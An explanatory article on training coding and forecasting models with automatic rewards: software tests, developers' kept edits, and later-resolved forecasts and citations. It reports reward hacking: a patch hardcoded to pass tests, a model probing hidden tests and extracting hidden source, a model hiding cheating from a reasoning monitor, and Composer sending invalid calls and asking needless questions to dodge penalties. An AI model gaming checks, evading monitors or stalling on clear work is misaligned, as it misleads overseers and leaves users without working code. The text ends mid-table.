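Developers can use software tests to reward a model for its code without asking anyone to judge it. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, this worked much better than rewarding approval. However, the reward is only as good as the tests, and users may need the code to do more than pass them.

### From a bug report to a reward

Most training tasks of this kind come from open-source projects, whose code and history are public. A user describes a problem in an issue, and a developer fixes it with a patch (a set of changes to the code) and usually adds tests. In the training task, the model gets the issue and the project's repository (the store of all its code) as it was before the fix, but not the new tests.

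OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how this works in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from 12 Python projects. Each task has one set of tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. A second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which shows that the patch broke nothing else. As a reward, this becomes

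R = 1 if every test in both sets passes, and 0 otherwise

Training then compares several attempts at the same task. In a simple version, the model makes eight attempts, each earning a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training program subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If two attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

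A patch can earn the full reward and still be useless. Suppose a shop should charge £9 to ship parcels of up to 20 kg and £18 for heavier ones, but its code charges £9 for everything. The issue says that a 25 kg parcel cost £9. The hidden tests check that a 25 kg parcel costs £18 and that a 5 kg parcel still costs £9. This patch passes both:

```
def shipping_cost(weight):
    if weight == 25:
        return 18
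    return 9
```

The shop still charges £9 for a 30 kg parcel. Hiding the tests usually makes this trick difficult because the model has no access to their inputs, but here the issue included the input. The patch would have failed an additional test at 30 kg.

### Why the signal spread

Tests became a popular reward in 2025 largely because they take little time and labour to use. *Research Update* (2025) from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that tests are reusable, run quickly and need no manual review. They also nearly always give the same result on the same patch, whereas InstructGPT's contractors often disagreed.

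In July 2025, the research group Agentica and the company Together AI released DeepSWE, a coding agent. They started with Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B and trained it only by reinforcement learning, on about 4,500 tasks from real repositories. A patch earned a reward of 1 if it passed a selection of the task's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. After 200 training steps, the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench, had risen from 23% to 42%. The run took six days on 64 graphics processors, and nobody had to compare patches. But SWE-bench Verified also judges patches by running tests, so the gain does not show how many of the extra successful patches a project's maintainers would have wanted.

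### How often the tests are wrong

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from the original benchmark. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation, later estimated that 5% to 10% of these were still flawed.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 benchmark problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them (about 82). Even if the other 362 problems are sound, about 16% of the benchmark is seriously faulty.

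The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one particular implementation. In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description had left out. One such task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three.

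Training tasks built in the same way probably have similar faults, which can teach a model the wrong thing. Suppose four of eight attempts fix a bug correctly, but only one happens to use the name that the tests import. Measured against the average reward for the group, that attempt scores +0.875, while the other three correct attempts score −0.125, the same as the four wrong ones, so the model learns to guess the names the original developer chose.

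Because the auditors chose problems that a strong model often failed, they were likely to find tests that were too strict and unlikely to find tests that were too lenient. Lenient tests are the greater danger in a reward, since a model that finds a way past them is rewarded for it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, found some lenient tests in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement in February. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, and experienced engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. Lenient tests were the engineers' most common choice of main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% according to the agents. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

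The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so at least 7.7% of the benchmark must be broken tasks that the best model passed. By the engineers' count, it is at least 14.4%. Lenient tests could explain part of this, and a model may also guess an unstated requirement or already know the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes.

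Models can also remember solutions from pretraining. In its February audit, OpenAI noted that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

### When a model attacks the test

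Some models pass by interfering with the test. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

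| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. Other test results and the long-term trend led METR to think the model was not far beyond its competitors, so the last figure is almost certainly much too high.

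If a training program checks only whether the tests pass, it scores attempts as in the last row. Every undetected exploit earns a reward of 1, which makes the model more likely to try it again. METR's results do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol learned to cheat this way, and METR notes that a task's wording can also affect how often a model cheats. But it seems unlikely that models cheat because they misunderstand what users want. In June 2025, METR reported that models which exploited its scoring code showed that they knew users did not want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked.

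### Whether maintainers want the code

A patch can genuinely fix the problem and still be unwelcome to the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge and have to read, extend and repair the code for years.

In a 2025 study, METR gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of the model's patches, each for a different task, and judged whether a maintainer could merge them without substantial extra work. None was ready, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one had a fault in its core functionality that the developers' tests had missed.

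A patch that nobody would merge can still save time. METR estimated that the four passing patches would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, while the original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. By that estimate, a maintainer who starts from such a patch would save about 50 minutes, minus the time spent reading it. These are rough estimates from very few patches, and a more direct measurement gave the opposite result. METR reported that in the randomised trial the tasks came from, experienced developers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025. That trial comes close to measuring usefulness as a difference between two results, because it compared how long developers took with and without the tools.

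In March, METR (2026) published a larger study in which four actual maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch, and asked them to accept it or request changes as they normally would.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this correction, maintainers would still have turned down roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when tests did. The correction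 is uncertain because, with only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

Maintainers rejected some patches because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere or did not fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed errors as well as problems of style. METR estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but 8 minutes when it meant approval by the maintainers.

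The maintainers also reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct work, but OpenAI deliberately examined the problems that models kept failing, and METR's 27 issues were not a random sample either.

The models in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Better instructions might fix many of the problems, and the study included no model newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

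### Testing for more than a pass

One response is to put more of what maintainers want into the automatic check. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote the 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and the criteria for accepting a patch. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

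Some of these criteria can be checked mechanically, like an ordinary test. For example, the grading program runs the model's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail if they detect the bug. Another check limits which files a patch may change. A language model also adjusts the tests when a correct solution uses different names from those the tests expect, which addresses the fault in the `get_annotation` task.

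Other criteria depend on a maintainer's judgement. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send every warning through a new function, but it used the function only for the first line of a long warning and wrote the other lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same text either way, but a later change to the function could separate the first line from the rest. The maintainer treated this as a reason to reject the patch.

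At the launch in June, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 34.3% on the 100 hardest. Models have since scored higher on a revised version. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, a third-party copy of the leaderboard, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% on the 100 hardest tasks in early October. The scores are not directly comparable, partly because version 1.1 gives zero to runs flagged for unfair internet use, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

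Grading code quality against a rubric brings opinion back into the score, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. To find weaknesses in the rubric, they had each task's author try to pass with a deliberately bad patch, then write a good patch in an unexpected style to see whether the criteria rejected it. Both checks would also be useful for a rubric used as a reward, although reinforcement learning would search for weaknesses far more persistently than one author can.

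### Rewarding outcomes or steps

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a non-profit research lab, argued that training on final results favours whatever achieves the score, including ways of gaming it. They proposed building systems from steps that people can understand, and supervising those steps instead of the results. Someone who reads the shipping patch sees at once that it handles only one weight, even though it passes both tests. Process supervision can also work where no outcome is available, as with a long-range forecast.

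However, somebody has to decide what a good step is. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek gave this as one reason it abandoned grading steps, in its 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, a model trained on mathematics and code with automatic checks. The company found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. Labelling by hand did not scale, and a learned step grader led to reward hacking. Human graders may also prefer confident writing, as InstructGPT-style raters do, or mark down an unfamiliar method that works.

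In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. When they rewarded the whole sequence for passing, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. When they instead rewarded the test-writing step according to a judgement of the tests themselves, this behaviour did not develop, because the model no longer earned reward for writing a weak test that its code later passed.

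In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe a model that learned to cheat while training on coding tasks, for example by ending the program before all the tests had run. The model often stated its plan in its written reasoning, where another language model could detect it. Penalising such statements reduced the cheating at first, but under strong training pressure the model kept cheating and stopped mentioning it. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR lists OpenAI's decision not to train against written reasoning as a reassuring practice, because it puts less pressure on the model to conceal its intentions.

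Individual steps can be rewarded without a person labelling them. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), by Cui, Yuan and colleagues, trains a reward model only on whether final answers are correct, then uses its token probabilities to score each part of an answer. On mathematics and coding, this improved results by 6.9% over rewarding outcomes alone and made learning about 2.5 times as efficient. However, any fault in the final check carries over to the step scores. If the shipping tests accept the patch that works only for 25 kg parcels, the line that handles only that weight will receive higher step scores.

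Earlier comparisons used mathematics, where people can check each line. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (OpenAI, 2023) used 800,000 human labels for individual solution steps. A reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78% of test problems, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers. The researchers used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, so they did not test what a language model would learn if trained with either one.

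In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained language models with both kinds of feedback. Rewarding only the final answer produced about as many correct answers as supervising the steps, with less labelling. But getting the reasoning right required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated such feedback. Checking only the final answer would miss faulty reasoning, which appeared in 3.4% of the solutions with correct answers in their best results, compared with 14.0% for the previous best system.

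## Code rewarded by what developers keep

A code editor can record whether a developer accepts, changes or deletes a piece of code. These records can serve as a reward signal and, unlike automated tests, nobody has to write them. Cursor, a company that makes an editor of the same name, has used such records to train two models. Tab completes code while a developer types, and Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. The results below come from Cursor's own posts, and no outside group seems to have checked them.

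### When Tab should show a suggestion

Tab predicts a developer's next change each time they type a character or move the cursor, which happens more than 400 million times a day. If its confidence is high enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the developer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes the code does not contain enough information for anyone to guess what comes next.

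Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), describe an earlier solution from GitHub Copilot, a competing tool. Copilot used a separate small model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. It showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when to show nothing, so it turned to reinforcement learning. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

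0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so showing nothing is better. Rewards of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one would set the threshold at t. A developer who chooses 25% treats the benefit of one accepted suggestion as equal to the harm of three rejected ones.

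The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If developers typed as much as before, they were interrupted less often but accepted about the same number of suggestions, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and developers accepted 30, the new one would show 79, and developers would again accept about 30 but reject only 49 instead of 70.

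A reward for acceptance alone also favours easy guesses. Suppose a short completion has a 60% chance of acceptance and saves two seconds, while a longer one has a 30% chance and saves thirty. The simplified reward gives them 0.35 and 0.05, although the longer one saves 9 seconds on average, compared with 1.2 for the short one. Cursor's actual reward accounts for a suggestion's size. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised Copilot for acceptance, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code.

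### Composer's five-hour loop

Most training for coding agents takes place in simulated projects. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), argue that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it, and that a simulated user brings errors of its own. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on live use, in a cycle that takes about five hours:

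1. Cursor releases a version of Composer and records how people respond to it.
2. It converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. It updates the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The speed keeps the data "on-policy", meaning that it comes from the model being updated or a nearly identical one. Suppose yesterday's version explained its edits too briefly, and people reacted well whenever it explained more. Today's version already explains more. Another update based on yesterday's reactions would make the explanations longer still, even if people now find them tedious. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make such over-optimisation more likely. The reward is noisy even with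 fresh data, so each update needs a large batch.

In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the project 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor gives no margins of error. It also reports that response times fell by 10.3%, which alone might have prevented some of the complaints.

In another post, Cursor defines a similar measure, the Keep Rate, as the share of an agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. If developers keep 80% of edits, the rule of thumb used earlier for advertisements gives about 7,700 edits per version to detect a relative rise of 2.28%, a small number for a popular editor.

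### Two reward hacks

Composer works by sending tool calls, which are commands such as a request to read a file. Cursor at first discarded every training example that contained an invalid call, so an invalid call could never bring a negative reward. Composer learned to send invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

The training process can explain these broken calls without any intention, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. On a hard task, most valid attempts fail, and each failure makes similar attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible attempts must add up to 1, broken calls, which training never penalises, become more likely. Suppose Composer starts out making valid attempts 98% of the time and broken calls 2% of the time. If penalties cut the weight of valid attempts to a tenth, broken calls rise to 17%. Cursor fixed the problem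 by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so code it did not write could not lower that part of the reward. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too many questions. Without a correction, its rate of editing would have fallen steeply.

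If an edit earned 1 when the user kept it and −1 otherwise, and a question earned 0, the model would do better by asking whenever an edit had less than a 50% chance of being kept, even if the request was clear. Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, which works well because a developer who sees no suggestion carries on typing. But a developer who asks Composer to fix a bug still has the bug if Composer only responds with a question.

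Cursor noticed the change because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code, and it adjusted the reward until that rate was stable. It has not published the adjustment. One possible adjustment is a small penalty for each question. If asking a question earned −0.4, the model in the example would make any edit with more than a 30% chance of surviving, but it would also ask fewer of the questions that users need.

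### Whether users expose a hack

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any flaw in how Cursor collects reactions or converts them into rewards can become a source of reward. But they argue that a hack is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. People who are trying to finish their work are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report.

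Cursor's later experience supports the point about simulations. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes training tasks in which an agent removes a feature from a project and the model has to rebuild it, with the project's tests as the reward. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out how the deleted function had been declared. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Cursor used monitoring agents to find both workarounds.

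The point about users is weaker. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it leads to a better model by definition. That is correct, but a model could not hack such a reward. Broken calls and needless questions both increased the model's reward because the reward left out something users wanted. Cursor says it discovered the problem with questions through its own monitoring, and many users probably just answered the question and kept working.

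Users can also expose only the failures they notice, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. For example, a developer who tries the shipping function only with a 25 kg parcel will see the right price and keep the code. Composer will have been rewarded for the edit long before a customer with a 30 kg parcel pays too little.

Fewer developers may now be reading the code they keep. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports from Cursor's data that the share of Cursor users who let agents create commits (saved sets of changes) without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. A colleague may still review the code afterwards, but code that nobody reads stays in the project by default. Suppose people who read an agent's edits keep 70% of them, and people who don't read them keep 95%. If the share of people who don't read them rose from 10% to 40%,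 the average kept would rise from 72.5% to 80% even if the model did not improve. A randomised A/B test would allow for this because both groups would contain the same mix of people, but each individual reward would still carry less information about the code.

### Whether kept code saves time

A developer who keeps an edit prefers it to no edit, but may still have lost time on prompting, waiting and corrections. The METR trial included that time and found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI.

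Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They described each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had forecast a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

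The developers accepted less than 44% of the code the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean it up. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning AI output and another 4% waiting for it. Even so, they produced 47% more lines of code per hour of expected task time when they could use AI. A reward based on the amount of code, or on the developers' opinion of the tool, would have favoured AI in this trial even though it slowed them down.

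Although AI slowed the developers down, some said that working with it took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues found signs that the slowdown came partly from how well the developers knew their projects and how large the projects were, so they do not extend the finding to new or unfamiliar code.

The tools have since improved, and METR (2026) tried to measure the change in a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks.

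| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. The trial therefore missed much of the work where people expected AI to save the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Some participants ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, so they found it hard to say how long either had taken.

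Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The refusals show that developers value the tools highly, but they are weaker evidence about speed, because developers in the first trial were also sure that AI made them faster.

### From commits to software that people use

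*The productivity impact of coding agents*, a post from Cursor, reports a University of Chicago study in which companies merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor's agent became the default. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for others to review, so a merged one is a stronger signal than a kept edit. But Becker and colleagues caution that such counts can rise without any gain in productivity, for example when people split the same work into smaller pieces.

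*Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites work in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests generated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The maintainers in METR's review accepted a much smaller share of AI patches, perhaps because nobody had chosen the tasks to suit the model or corrected the code before they saw it.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share projects. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared the pair's output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

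| Output | Increase with autocomplete | Increase with agents used alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The combined increase in commits was about 180% when autonomous agents are included. Releases rose by about 30%, excluding autonomous agents because they cannot publish a release themselves. Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks. Someone still has to review, test and finish the code, and writing it faster does little to speed up those stages. Kept edits belong near the top of the table, where the increases are largest but are the weakest evidence about finished software.

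The tools were not assigned at random, and people may adopt a tool just as they get busy. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. They found no lasting effect from GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, but commits rose by about 23% after people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Busy periods are therefore unlikely to explain most of the increase in commits, but they could explain a larger share of the much smaller increase in releases.

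The researchers also looked at four software marketplaces. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may not have time to find and try them, and the data cannot separate these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable without being downloaded.

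### Longer tasks

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to run in the background for hours and return finished work. Feedback will then be rarer, but they expect it to be clearer, because the user will judge a complete result instead of one edit. Someone who gets back a working checkout page can better judge whether the agent helped than someone who sees only the first ten lines of its code.

Longer tasks also make the five-hour loop harder to maintain. If a task takes four hours and its user looks at the result the next morning, Cursor will have had time to replace the model several times. It could wait for the user's reaction and train less often, or train on reactions to an older version and accept a greater risk of over-optimisation. Cursor will also have less data. If a developer who used to judge twenty edits a day now judges two finished tasks, collecting the same number of reactions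 takes ten times as long.

A single reward for a long task also gives little indication of which step to change. In Composer 2.5's training, one attempt could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model called a tool that did not exist, it received an error message and carried on, and one mistake among hundreds of calls barely affected the final reward. Cursor now inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and recalculates the model's probabilities with the hint included. This makes the wrong tool less likely, and training moves the model towards the new probabilities for that one turn. Kleine Buening and colleagues used a user's next message in much the same way. Cursor's hint instead describes behaviour the company wants, so the training uses Cursor's judgement of individual steps as well as the user's judgement of the result.

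### Consent to training on live work

Code is often confidential, and the person typing it may not own it. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* states that when a user turns Privacy Mode off, the company may store code, prompts and editing actions and train its models on them. With Privacy Mode on, it does not train on the customer's data. The mode is on by default for team members, and administrators can prevent them from turning it off. Under Anthropic's *Data policies*, individual Claude Code users choose whether the company may train on their sessions, while it does not train on business customers' data unless they choose to provide it.

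These rules affect what the model learns. If most teams leave the default in place, Cursor's rewards come mainly from people working alone and from teams that opted out of Privacy Mode. These users may judge which edits are worth keeping differently from a bank or a hospital with strict review. Cursor hopes to tailor Composer to particular organisations, but to do so with live training, it would need permission from the customers its defaults protect.

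Data that users let a company train on can also be used more widely than they expect. In the Composer 2.5 post, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model with the AI company SpaceXAI, using the two companies' "combined data". Cursor did not specify whether this included users' code. Privacy settings also cover only what the company may learn from users, not how live training affects their work. The developers who received Composer's needless questions had to deal with them while working until Cursor corrected the flaw.

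## Citations and resolved forecasts as later labels

Cursor usually learns within an hour whether a programmer kept an edit. Other results appear weeks or years later, in records separate from the text. For example, newspapers report who won an election, and databases count how often researchers cite a paper. Model developers can match an old text to such a record and use the result to label it.

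Developers can train a model on questions about past events without waiting for results. They can take a question that was open last July, have the model answer it and score the answer at once. But the model has to answer as if it were still July. If it sees anything written later, it can earn the reward by finding the result, and it will learn little about answering questions whose results nobody knows yet.

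### How later information leaks in

A model asked to forecast an event may recall the result instead if its training text continues past the date when the answer became known. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of asking whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) found substantial leakage both with standard prompting and with unfiltered search.

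Published cutoff dates are only a rough guide to what a model was trained on. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that in the training text of OLMo-2, an openly documented model, documents from the US central bank's rate-setting committee ended on 2 November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff. Test scores are also hard to interpret, because someone who cannot know the results will not necessarily score 50%. For example, someone who always guesses that the economy grew will usually be right.

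Search engines also leak answers, even when the search allows only pages from before the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google with this restriction on 393 forecasting questions. For 41% of them, at least one returned page directly revealed the answer. Some pages had changed since their listed date, and others showed links to newer stories. A model's forecasts looked far more accurate when it used documents with strong leaks than when it used documents without any.

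Even the choice of questions can reveal outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that newspapers write less about a company after it shuts down. If a developer generates questions from 2025 news, a question about a company's results that year suggests that the company survived.

### Turning news into forecasting questions

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting model on questions built from dated news. They work at Lightning Rod Labs, which offers a platform for generating such data. They used only news articles published up to a cutoff date to write each yes-or-no question about a later event, and left out articles with missing or ambiguous dates.

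A separate language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read later sources and decided whether the event had happened. It never saw the forecasts. The researchers discarded questions it could not settle with high confidence and used the remaining 5,120 for training. These had forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested the forecasting model on 500 similar questions from February 2025 onwards and on 293 questions people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website.

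Discarding uncertain questions could bias the labels, because newspapers rarely report that nothing happened. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen, and the resolver confirms the outcomes of all 30 but only 45 of the 70 that don't. In the remaining data, events would happen 40% of the time instead of 30%. A test set built the same way would not reveal this error, so the Metaculus questions are an important check.

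### Scoring a probability

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, which reasoned about each question four times and ended each attempt with a probability p. The reward was the log score:

log p if the event happened, and log(1 − p) if it did not

The researchers compared each forecast's reward with the average for its group, as in training on software tests. If the four forecasts are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% and the event happens, the 80% forecast receives the highest reward, although 60% may have been the better estimate. One outcome can't show which estimate was best, but over many similar questions the forecast that matches the true frequency receives the highest average reward.

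They also tested the model with the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

Both scores penalise unjustified confidence, unlike the labellers and reward models that rated confident answers higher. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecast of 90% averages 0.25, which is no better than always forecasting 50%.

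The calibration error below is the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.243 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.198 | 0.10 |

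Training lowered the Brier score on Metaculus by 27%, and the trained model beat one with seven times as many parameters. But the untrained model did only about as well as a forecaster who always says 50%. The other comparisons were also with language models, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 23% of the Metaculus questions had resolved as "yes", a forecaster who always said 23% would have matched the trained model's score of about 0.18.

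Turtel and colleagues state that all the training events resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff. Outsiders cannot easily confirm this, because Alibaba released the model, Qwen3-32B, in April 2025, after the last training forecast date. The model's poor scores before forecasting training suggest that it had memorized few of the results, or at least did not use them.

### A clean but narrow signal

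The shopping chatbot earned higher ratings by misleading its customers, but a model cannot improve its forecasting score this way, because an election result does not depend on how persuasively the model explains its forecast. The resolver can make mistakes, but the model's wording cannot cause them. A forecast can change the outcome, however, if people act on it. For example, a prediction that a bank will run out of cash could start the withdrawals that make it come true.

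So far, the method has covered only yes-or-no questions that resolve within days or weeks and leave a public record. Rewarding only the final answer can also reinforce faulty reasoning, as it can in mathematics.

An accurate forecast is not always useful. Someone who learns that a strike will probably stop their train benefits if they can take a bus instead, but gains little if the train is the only way to travel. The forecast's Brier score, which measures its accuracy, is the same in both cases.

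### Citations as labels for research papers

For research papers, the later record is often a citation count. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) call their use of this record reinforcement learning from community feedback. From 2.1 million preprints published through 2024, they built 720,341 pairs of papers, about 83% of them in physics. They matched the papers in each pair by narrow field and approximate date, since older papers and those in larger fields have more chances to collect citations. The preferred paper had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the preferred paper's count.

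They trained language models to read the titles, abstracts and publication dates of both papers, reason about them and choose the more cited paper. The reward was 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. In testing, they gave a model each pair in both orders and counted the pair as correct only if the model chose the right paper both times, so independent guesses would score 25%. The table shows the results for the 30-billion-parameter model.

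| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
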